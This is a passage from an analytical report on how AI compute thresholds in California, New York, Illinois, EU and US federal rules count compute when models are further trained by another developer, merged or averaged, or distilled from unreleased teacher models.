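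SB 53 also has no rule for the sale of a model. If A sells all its rights in the 1.2 × 10^26 model to a company that does no training of its own, the buyer is not a frontier developer. A is still one but no longer controls the model. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized" modification or transfer, but a sale is an authorised transfer.

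### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and amended it in 2026. In the 2025 text, a frontier model needed more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. The duties applied to a developer that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The second condition counts each developer's compute separately, in dollars. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, B's share in the running example would cost about $42 million and the whole model about $98 million, so B would probably have had no duties even if A's spending had counted.

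The 2025 text also had two provisions that SB 53 lacks. The first treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The second made the buyer take over the duties when a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none. The second provision would not have changed the running example, because A's model was below the threshold when B received it, but it would have made the buyer responsible for a 1.2 × 10^26 model that A sold outright.

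New York's amended version appears to follow SB 53 closely. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states' laws "materially identical". If so, New York now shares California's ambiguity about inherited compute, and its threshold no longer has a separate branch for distilled models. The comparison is about thresholds, so it does not show whether New York kept its rule on sales.

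### Illinois changed the definition of a developer

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a framework or commission yearly outside audits until 2028. It copies California's definition of a frontier model, including the "preceding foundation model" clause. It too has no provision on distillation.

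The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains or starts training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It omits California's phrase about what the person "has used, or intends to use". B can still argue that the compute it used to train the model, 6 × 10^25, falls short of the specifications. But the Illinois wording can also be read to mean that B trained a model whose compute, counted as the act directs, meets them. The cumulative reading is therefore stronger in Illinois than in California.

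Latham describes the definitions as materially identical and concludes that any developer in scope in California or New York will almost certainly be in scope in Illinois. That seems right, but a developer in scope in Illinois may not be in scope in the other two states. In the running example, B has a good argument in California that it is not a frontier developer and a weaker one in Illinois. The difference in wording therefore matters in a handoff, even if it makes no difference to a company that trains its own models.

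Illinois also defines "person", which SB 53 does not. The term includes joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B planned the two stages together, the group is arguably one person that used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make it a frontier developer on either reading. The act does not specify which member must then file the reports. If B instead downloads A's openly released model without any contact with A, it is hard to describe the two as acting in concert.

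Section 18 of the act comes closest to a rule on sales. From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. It must renew the statement every year and whenever ownership of the model changes. The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's training compute or the buyer's identity. The agency may ask for more, but unless it does, it would learn little from a renewal except that the model had been sold.

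It is also unclear whether a buyer can be penalized. The duty to file falls on large frontier developers, and a buyer that trained nothing is probably not one. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model" without a current disclosure, and the act does not define a large frontier model. The agency could try to apply this penalty to a buyer, though the buyer could fairly object that it had no duty to file.

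Illinois legislators considered a clause on modified models. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May. One sentence would have provided that the original trainer of a frontier model is not a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person creates a modified version. Another would have made the person who modified the model a frontier developer only if that person met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The enacted law contains neither sentence.

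The clause would not have resolved the running example, because it applied to modified versions of a frontier model and A's model was not a frontier model. It also left open whether B must count A's compute to see if B meets the definition. The clause would have been more useful where A had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because it would have made clear that A is not responsible for B's version. But it was badly drafted for that purpose. Read literally, it could have released A from its duties for the original model as soon as anyone else modified it. Without the clause, Illinois law leaves the same uncertainty as California law about whether a model that B has changed is still one of A's.

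### Earlier designs

The 10^26 figure came from the Biden order, Executive Order 14110. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois's threshold mirrors the one above which the order required reports to the federal government. The order did not mention further training. It based its threshold on the compute used to train a model, which suggests a total for the whole model, but it placed the reporting duty on companies developing such models. It left open whether B was developing a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations or only adding 6 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model.

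California's vetoed SB 1047 had a rule on further training. The bill would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Anyone who then fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it.

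SB 1047 was therefore clear when A's model was already above 10^26 operations. If A had used 1.2 × 10^26, B's 6 × 10^25 would have been twice the fine-tuning line, and B would have been the developer of the new model. In the running example the line did not apply, because A's model was not covered. B would have had duties only if its model met the general test of more than 10^26 operations, which again raised the question of whether to include A's share. A half-trained model just under the threshold could receive much further training without triggering the fine-tuning rule. SB 53, the current law, has no such line, so it is less clear than the vetoed bill about models above the threshold and no clearer about those below it.

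The third design was an export control. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which created a new category of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. (An ECCN is a code in the US list of goods whose export may need a licence.) The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It excluded weights that anyone can download, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

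The control attached to the weights, whoever had trained them, which makes a handoff much less important. Two provisions also dealt directly with later training:

- A note on weights produced abroad with controlled American technology kept them in the category after anyone had "further trained or modified" them. The examples were fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights in a less precise format). There was no minimum amount of training after which the weights became someone else's.
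- The operators of approved data centres could not train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", outside a list of favoured countries without permission. They could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

The phrase "in whole or in part" is the clearest reference to split training in any of these American texts. If B kept the finished 1.4 × 10^26 model closed, its 6 × 10^25 stage would appear to count as training part of a controlled model, even though that stage alone was below the threshold. The 25 per cent allowance would not have helped B, because it applied to fine-tuning a model that was already controlled. Even if A's model had used 1.2 × 10^26, the allowance would have been only 3 × 10^25, half of what B added.

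The 25 per cent figure only limited what approved data centres could do. It did not determine when a further-trained model became a new one. The rule had a separate test for closed models built from open ones, and law firms have summarised that test in conflicting ways.

None of this took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not require compliance until 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau then announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Even so, an export control has an advantage over the state laws when a model passes between developers, because it regulates the movement of the weights and can work without first identifying the developer.

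### Federal policy in 2026

The White House has since finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the administration does not plan to publish the details. One leaked detail is that the framework excludes open-weight models. If that is correct, a second developer could start from any openly released model, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework would cover a closed version it built or how the government would count the compute.

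A federal definition could eventually change the state laws. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, where consistent with the act's purposes. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress adopted a compute threshold that excluded inherited compute, California would have a reason to do the same.

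### The running example under each rule

The table assumes that B acts independently of A.

| Rule | Does inherited compute count? | Who has the duties? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably yes for the model, probably no for the developer | A person who trained the model or initiated its training, and used or intends to use 10^26 | Probably nobody; B on the cumulative reading |
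| New York, RAISE Act (2025 text) | Not stated | A developer that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Probably nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | As in California, if Latham & Watkins is right that the thresholds match | As in California | Probably nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably yes for the model, unclear for the developer | A person, or a group acting in concert, that trains or starts training a frontier model | Unclear; B's argument for exemption is weaker than in California |
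| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not stated | Companies developing models above 10^26 | Unclear |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not stated when the base model is below 10^26 | The original developer, or whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Unclear; the fine-tuning line does not apply |
| Export rule, ECCN 4E091 (abandoned) | Probably yes, since the control attached to the weights | Whoever exports the weights, and operators of approved data centres | Controls probably apply if B keeps the weights closed |

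## How is compute counted when separately trained models are merged or averaged?

In the running example, B trained A's model further, so there was a single line of descent. Merging joins two or more lines by combining the weights of separately trained models into one new model, usually without further training. This takes almost no compute, so counting only the last developer's own compute gives a total close to zero, however large the original models were. The European Commission instead counts the compute that went into all the combined weights. Models usually merge well only if they descend from the same base model, and adding up the parents' totals counts that base model's compute more than once.

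### What a merge does to the weights

The simplest merge is an average. Two models with the same structure have a number in each of the same positions, and averaging replaces each pair of numbers with its mean. A weight of 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40. For n models with weights W_1 to W_n:

W_merged = (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_n) ÷ n

Another method, task arithmetic, works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. A "task vector", in the terms of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, or ΔW_i = W_i − W_0. The person merging adds several of these vectors to the base, each multiplied by a chosen strength α:

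W_merged = W_0 + α_1 ΔW_1 + … + α_n ΔW_n

Adding the vectors for two tasks tends to give a model that can do both. A negative α subtracts a vector, which can remove what that fine-tuning taught the model. If every α is 1/n, the base weights cancel out and the result is the plain average.

Averaging n models with P weights each takes about n × P operations. For two models with a trillion weights each, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 chip could do at peak speed in under a hundredth of a second, although moving the weights in and out of memory takes far longer. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 50 trillion times as much compute.

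Finding a good way to merge models can take more compute than the merge itself. In the law firm note *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned mentions merging by evolutionary algorithm as a difficulty for compute thresholds. In this method, a program tries many ways of combining the models, tests each result, and varies the best ones. The tests take some compute, though normally far less than training the original models did.

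### Why the parents usually share an ancestor

In an early demonstration of averaging, *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one pre-trained model many times with different settings and averaged several of the results instead of keeping only the best. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, the average reached 90.94 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.78 for the best single version. With a smaller model they made 72 versions. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97 per cent, below the best single version's 80.38. Adding versions to the average one at a time, and keeping only those that did not lower accuracy on held-back images, gave 81.03.

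All those versions started from the same weights, which matters a great deal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared language models that started from different weights with ones that started from the same weights. Small models trained from different random weights scored 56 to 59 per cent on average across three multiple-choice tests. Averaging the weights of two such models gave 35 per cent, which is close to guessing, and averaging four was no better. The researchers also trained eight copies of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on the same mathematical text. Averaging the weights of all eight gave a model that scored 41.3 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 35.8 for a single copy and 24.3 for the original model.

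The usual explanation is that a network can store the same ability in many different arrangements of its weights. Models trained from different random starts end up with different arrangements, so a weight in a given position plays a different role in each model, and the average of the two values suits neither. Researchers often picture a landscape in which height is the model's error. Copies of one base model tend to stay in the same valley as they are trained further, so their average also has low error. Models trained separately from scratch end up in different valleys, and their average lies on the ridge between them, where error is high.

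Averaging can fail even when the models share a base. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, this can happen if developers fine-tuned the parents with very different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and averaging gets worse as the number of models grows and their tasks differ more. A shared base is also not strictly necessary, since methods exist for rearranging one network's weights to line up with another's. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports directly averaging Qwen models of different sizes after adapting their weights to a common shape. This worked when only a small share of one model went into the other, and the benefit depended on the pair of models and the test.

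A counting rule should therefore work whether or not the parent models are related. But legislators can expect most useful merges to combine related models, and in those cases adding the parents' totals counts some training twice.

### What the European rule includes

Under Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that creates a model by merging or averaging weights should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" in the cumulative total. This wording does not distinguish between weights the developer trained itself, bought or downloaded for free. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can obtain, but the annex has no similar exclusion for openly released weights.

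Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to train openly released models. They argue that records of how open models were made are often unreliable, and that anyone can already obtain those models' abilities with no effort. Under their rule, a developer that merged two open models would count only its own compute. They suggest an exception for models the same developer had openly released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count for the finished one. Even with the exception, two unconnected developers could merge each other's releases without counting the compute used to train them. The Commission's rule seems better on this point, because a merged model is just as capable when the models it was made from are public.

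The Commission's sentence leaves several cases open:

- **Discarded versions.** Suppose a developer fine-tunes 72 copies, keeps ten and averages them. Only ten sets of weights went into the result. But the Commission's rule on private synthetic data also counts the examples a developer throws away, and the same reasoning applies to the 62 discarded copies.
- **Tests that choose the weights.** The Commission excludes evaluations only when they are "purely diagnostic". An evolutionary search uses its test scores to decide which weights to keep, so those tests probably count.
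- **Subtracted task vectors.** The run that produced a subtracted vector shaped the final weights, so its compute presumably counts, even though the aim was to remove an ability. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the only purpose was to reduce risk to society.
- **Models that run side by side.** A developer can average the models' outputs instead of their weights. In the Llama experiment, this scored 40.6 per cent with eight copies, almost the same as merging them. No weights are combined, so the sentence on merging does not seem to apply. Harned describes a related method in which six open models read each other's answers and together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. Running several models for each question is expensive, which limits this gap.

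The guidelines also treat a provider's own merging differently from anyone else's, because all of a provider's later work on a model belongs to the same lifecycle. If A trains two versions of its base model and merges them, it still has one model. A literal reading would require A to add up the compute for both versions even if it never merged them. But under the annex's general rule, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, and training one version does nothing for the other. It therefore seems more sensible not to add them up when they are never merged.

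California's SB 53 does not mention merging. Its definition of a frontier model refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular. A merge could be treated as a modification of one of the original models, but the law does not make clear whether the compute used to train the other would then count.

### Counting the shared base once

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Two companies each take a copy and train it with a further 1 × 10^25, which gives models X and Y. Someone then averages X and Y to make model M. The lineage is a graph in which each arrow is either a training run or a merge:

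```
                         +-- run 2 (1 x 10^25) --> X --+
run 1 (7 x 10^25) --> base                             +-- average --> M
                         +-- run 3 (1 x 10^25) --> Y --+
```

One way to get the total for M is to list every training run from which arrows lead to M, and add each run once. If c_r is the compute of run r, and R(M) is the set of distinct runs behind M, then:

T(M) = sum of c_r over all runs r in R(M) = (7 + 1 + 1) × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25

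The other way is to add the parents' totals. X and Y each have 8 × 10^25 behind them, so:

S(M) = T(X) + T(Y) = (8 + 8) × 10^25 = 1.6 × 10^26

The two results differ by 7 × 10^25 because one of them counts the base model's compute twice. California's threshold of 10^26 lies between them. If every number were divided by ten, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would lie between them too. For two parent models X and Y, the correct total is T(X) + T(Y) minus the compute of the runs they share.

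Counting each run once is the better reading of every rule discussed so far. The AI Act refers to the amount of computation used to train the model, and the chips performed the operations in run 1 only once. In this example, adding the parents' totals overstates the compute by 78 per cent, far outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error.

The error from counting a shared base more than once grows with the number of parents. Suppose twelve companies each fine-tune a base with 1 per cent of its original compute, and someone merges all twelve versions. Counting the base once gives a total of 1.12 times its compute, while adding the parents' totals gives 12.12 times.

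Adding up the compute of merged models is more obviously a mistake when they all come from a single training run. The developers of A.X K2, a language model, averaged the last six checkpoints of its pre-training, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and found that the average was consistently better than any single checkpoint (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Extra-Merge* (2026) studies the same practice and uses a plain average of recent checkpoints as its standard baseline. Each of A.X K2's six checkpoints took nearly all of the run's compute to produce, so adding their totals would give almost six times the compute the developers used.

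To count shared training runs only once, the person merging needs to know which runs the parents have in common, as well as each parent's total. If all they know is that X and Y each have a total of 8 × 10^25, M's total could be as high as 1.6 × 10^26 if the two are unrelated, or barely above 8 × 10^25 if Y is a lightly changed copy of X. A rule requiring disclosure of only the total would therefore not be enough for merges.

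### Where one run ends and two models begin

Defining a "training run" and counting the compute of the run that produced the model doesn't avoid the graph, because a single run already contains a lot of merging.

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips work in parallel. Each group has a copy of the same weights W and processes its own share of the data to work out a correction g_i. The groups average their corrections and all apply the same one, so that with k groups and a learning rate η the new weights are:

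W − η × (g_1 + … + g_k) ÷ k

If each group instead applies its own correction, giving W − η × g_i, and the groups then average their weights, the result is exactly the same under the simplest training method. The match is only approximate with the optimisers that developers use in practice, because these keep a running record of past corrections. Ordinary parallel training is therefore close to merging separately trained models after every step.

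Nothing forces the groups to average so often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group trains its own copy for perhaps a few hundred steps. The groups then combine the changes they have made, and all restart from the result. They exchange data far less often, so the chips can be in different places. At the far end, the groups could train separately from a shared base to the end and average once, which is an ordinary merge. For training that lasts 100,000 steps:

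| Method | Steps between averages | Number of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parallel training | 1 | 100,000 |
| DiLoCo-style training | 500 | 200 |
| One merge at the end | 100,000 | 1 |

The arithmetic gives legislators no natural cutoff on this scale for what counts as "one run". If a law treated copies that go more than 1,000 steps without averaging as separate models, a developer could average every 1,001 steps, get almost the same result as averaging every 1,000, and count each copy separately.

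A test based on whether the average works would be less arbitrary, because copies that train apart for long enough can drift into different valleys. But how far they drift depends on the learning rate, the data and other choices. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes the exact conditions for successful merging as an open theoretical problem. A developer would also learn whether the average works only after training, too late to plan for its duties.

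Counting compute by location does not work either. The Biden order had separate reporting rules for very large computing clusters, and Harned points out that training spread over several sites might avoid such rules.

The question doesn't need an answer if each run is counted once. In the example, the two groups that added 1 × 10^25 each could have averaged at every step, every 500 steps or only at the end, and the total would still be 9 × 10^25. Adding the parents' totals instead gives a different answer for each schedule. With two groups, the recorded total at least doubles at each average, so ten averages would turn the 7 × 10^25 base into more than 7 × 10^28, over a hundred times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

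Counting only the longest line of training through the graph fails the same test. In the example, this method gives 8 × 10^25, the total for X or Y alone, which fits the idea that a merged model is about as capable as its best parent. But in parallel training, the longest line includes only one group's share of the work. If ten groups of chips split 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training equally, the longest line would be 5 × 10^25, half of California's threshold, although most developers would call this one run.

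### Does the sum overstate what a merged model can do?

The main objection to adding up the runs is that compute is used as a proxy for capability, and two merged models seldom equal one model trained with their joint compute. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) give good evidence for this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four open base models, merged them in groups of two to twelve, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of the six original merging methods, only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Merging all twelve versions with it raised average accuracy by about one percentage point over the base. Most of the individual versions were worse than the base, so merging did help, but the gain was small for twelve projects' worth of training.

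Other experiments are more favourable to merging. In the Llama experiment, a model made by averaging four copies scored 41.0 per cent. Each copy had made four passes over 4 billion tokens, so together they processed 64 billion. A single copy trained on 73 billion tokens of the same kind scored 39.2 per cent. The four copies also adjusted their weights after smaller batches of data, which itself helped, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it does not suggest that merging wasted the compute.

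*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a different kind of merge, in which several data owners train modules separately and a combined model uses them side by side as "experts", without averaging them. The combined model did better than a jointly trained model that used the same compute but half the data, and slightly worse than one that used all the data and twice the compute. It also beat the best earlier merging method, Branch-Train-Merge, by 10.1 per cent. On this evidence, counting all the compute used to train FlexOlmo's modules would not have overstated the combined model's ability by much, if at all. These were small research models, and it is uncertain whether the same would be true near 10^26 FLOP.

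The size of the possible overstatement also depends on how much of the compute is in the shared base. In the example, M's total of 9 × 10^25 is only 12.5 per cent more than X's, so even if the merge added no ability at all, the error would be within the Commission's margin. Most merges of fine-tuned models are like this, because most of the compute is in the shared base. The objection is stronger if the base is small and the branches are large. With a base of 10^25 and two branches of 5 × 10^25, each parent has 6 × 10^25 and the merged model has 1.1 × 10^26, which is 83 per cent more.

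A regulator could try to correct for this with a discount. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjustments in the opposite direction for other techniques. They suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer builds a model by reusing another one. Merging is not among the four techniques they examine, and a suitable discount for it would be hard to set. When Hitit and colleagues merged the same twelve versions of Llama 3.1 8B, task arithmetic raised accuracy by 1.6 points and another method lowered it by 8.8. No single discount would have suited both results, although the parent models and their compute were identical.

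The better reply to the objection is that the sum is easy to check and need not be final. Each run in the graph has an ordinary compute estimate, and nobody has to judge how much ability passed from parent to child. Under the AI Act, the provider can then argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Evidence for this is unusually easy to produce for a merged model, because anyone who holds the parents can run the same tests on all three models. If M scores within a point of X, and X is well behind the leading models, the provider has a strong case.

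This reply works less well in California, where the 10^26 threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model and SB 53 gives developers no procedure for rebutting that classification. A state that added up the compute of merged models without such a procedure would have to accept that some models exceed the threshold only because of how compute is counted.

### Who answers for a merge that cost nothing?

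If the two branches are increased to 2 × 10^25 operations each, X and Y each total 9 × 10^25 and M totals 1.1 × 10^26. A third person, C, unconnected to the other developers, downloads X and Y, averages them and releases M. Nobody has a model above 10^26 until C runs the merge, which takes perhaps 10^12 operations.

Under per-actor accounting, C has no duties. It may also have none under the cumulative reading of SB 53, because averaging two models' weights is not training in any normal sense. The same reasoning applies to the Illinois wording.

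The European position is similar if all the numbers are divided by ten. M's total is then 1.1 × 10^25, but C's own compute is far below the third of the original model's compute that would normally make C a provider. Even if the compute behind Y's branch counted as part of C's modification of X, that branch is only 22 per cent of X's total, which is still below a third. The test is also designed for a single original model, and C started with two. If the Commission learned of the merged model, it could still find that the merge had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

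There is a good argument for binding C, the only party that has M, can test it and decided to release it. The company that trained X may never have heard of Y. The argument against is that almost anyone can merge models. Hitit and colleagues used fine-tuned versions that anyone can download and an existing merging toolkit. If a base model is already above the threshold, every merge of two of its fine-tuned versions is too. A rule that bound everyone who made such a merge would put the duties of a leading AI company on people who had improved an open model by a point or less.

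A compromise is to ignore what C spent and ask how much training the merge brought together that no single parent already had. This is M's total minus the largest parent's total:

T(M) − largest parent's total = 1.1 × 10^26 − 9 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^25

The law would treat C as if it had trained X further with the 2 × 10^25 that went into Y's branch, which is 22 per cent of X's total. For the average of A.X K2's last six checkpoints, the figure is zero, because the final checkpoint already includes all the training. For the twelve lightly fine-tuned versions of one base, it is about 11 per cent. A legislator could then apply its minimum for further training to merges as well. It would have to add up successive merges. Otherwise, C could bring in a large amount of compute through a series of small merges.

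This rule is hard to apply because C cannot calculate the figure without knowing which training runs X and Y have in common, and the American state laws do not require either developer to disclose this.

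## Does a model's compute carry over when its weights do not?

A model's lineage follows its weights, so it leaves out earlier models from which the developer took something other than weights. The main case is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student usually starts from random weights, so a count based on weights includes only its own training compute, even though it can get much of its ability from the teacher.

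### What a student gets from its teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next words. If a passage reads "the ship sailed into the" and the next word is "harbour", the text shows only that one word. The teacher might give 60 per cent to "harbour", 15 to "port" and 5 to "bay", and the student learns from all of these. For each token, the student's training reduces

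loss = − sum over a of p_T(a) × log q_S(a)

where p_T(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to a candidate token a, and q_S(a) is the student's. Researchers call the teacher's probabilities soft labels.

In the other form, the teacher generates answers or worked solutions, and the student trains on them like any other data. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, so it can use a teacher that it can only query online. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defines distillation broadly enough to cover both forms. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

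Either way there are three amounts of compute to consider, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's work in producing the outputs. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine them in one formula for soft labels. With the usual approximation of two operations per weight to run a model on one token, it becomes:

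C ≈ (6 × P_S × D_S) + (2 × P_T × D_S) + (6 × P_T × D_T)

P_S and P_T are the numbers of weights in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. Busbridge and colleagues include or omit the second and third terms depending on whether the teacher already exists and whether its developer can reuse its outputs. Regulators disagree about whether to count these two terms.

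The second term can be large. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student and labels every token, producing the labels takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Generating synthetic training data usually takes less compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

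### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

A weight-based lineage includes model expansion, in which a developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network, fills in the rest with new weights, and continues training. Under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, a developer that trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 5 × 10^24 to expand it has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

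Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns from the demonstrations of trained models, so these teachers are outside its lineage. Reincarnation reuses an earlier model in one of several ways to speed up training, and the earlier model is in the lineage only if the new one starts from its weights.

### How much compute does reuse save?

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation can save up to about ten times the compute, and that expansion can save 20 to 76 per cent. They did no experiments of their own for these figures, which come from papers dating from 2018 to 2024. The main results behind the tenfold figure are:

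| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Student's size with the teacher's | 7.5 times |
| DistilBERT | Student's size with the teacher's | 40 per cent |
| Orca | Student's compute with ChatGPT's | 10 times |
| MiniMA | Student's compute with the teacher's | 50 times |
| MiniLLM | Compute to match a model trained without a teacher | 60 per cent |
| Kickstarted agents | Training steps to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6 times |
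| Reincarnated agents | Compute to match the previous agent | 10 to 15 times |

The first four rows show that a student is smaller or uses less compute than its teacher, but the student may also be less capable. The saving that matters for a threshold is relative to the compute a developer would have needed to reach the student's level without a teacher, which these rows don't measure. Only MiniLLM provides this comparison for language models, and its 60 per cent saving is a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure savings.

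The estimates for expansion are based on the right comparison, but they come from small, old models. The 76 per cent saving was for DeiT-B, an image model, and the highest figure for a language model is about 60 per cent, for a small GPT. The savings are real, so even a complete count of a grown model's compute is somewhat lower than what an equivalent model would take from scratch. A model that would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take 8 × 10^24 with a 50 per cent saving, which is below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the thresholds for expanded models, or cutting them to a fifth to be cautious. But a grown model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could match an ordinary run of between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, depending on the saving, so any fixed adjustment would be wrong for many models.

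Busbridge and colleagues, mainly at Apple, ran a much larger controlled study of distillation in 2025, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training does as well or better. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because the student cannot imitate it well enough.

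They found that if total compute includes the teacher's training, the best distilled student is always worse than a model of the same size trained normally with the same total compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

If distillation helped, a student's ability lies roughly between what you would expect from its own training compute and what you would expect from the compute of the whole project. Cutting the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, can amount to placing a student above that range. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher and 1.1 × 10^25 on a student, the lower threshold would cover the student, although the whole project used about 3 × 10^25, which is below the original threshold.

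The range is limited because Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction error on English web text, and their students learned only from soft labels. A student trained on a reasoning model's worked solutions might gain more than the formula predicts, at least on the tasks those solutions cover.

### The teacher that nobody releases

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, which they call the "incognito" model, and never puts it on the market. The developer then distils it into a smaller model below the threshold and sells that one. Customers get much of the large model's ability, but the developer avoids the duties that come with selling a large model. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the plan's success depends on how well regulators verify compute and whether they check for unreleased models.

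A developer can have good commercial reasons for distilling a smaller model from a larger one. Smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, and Epoch AI says the practice is increasingly standard at the leading companies. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one, Behemoth, which was unreleased when the smaller two came out. So a regulator could not infer from the method alone that a developer intended to evade the law.

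The EU's rules seem poorly suited to a teacher model that is never released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers the teacher. The European Commission expects notification from companies that train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market", and that wording does not clearly cover a teacher that stays private.

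California's SB 53 does better, because some of its duties apply to the developer. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a teacher is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. If it is a large frontier developer, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the teacher internally. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student unless the student is itself a frontier model. If the teacher took 9 × 10^25 operations and the student 3 × 10^25, the company would have no duties under SB 53.

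### One student, counted under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training data with it, and trains a student model on that data with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Treatment | Teacher's training | Generating the data | Student's training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Left out | Left out | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
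| European Commission, data published | Left out | Left out | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| European Commission, data kept private | Left out | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.35 × 10^26 |

Only the last treatment puts the student above California's threshold. All of them put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but if every number in the table were divided by ten, only the last would.

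The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. It recommends counting each jointly trained model separately and ignoring discarded branches, which implies that a teacher model's compute doesn't count toward the student's total. Presumably the compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count either, for the same reason.

The European Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, although the teacher contributes to its student's capabilities. The annex gives no reason. Casper and colleagues read the Commission's earlier draft as counting this compute and praised it for that, so the Commission may have changed its mind.

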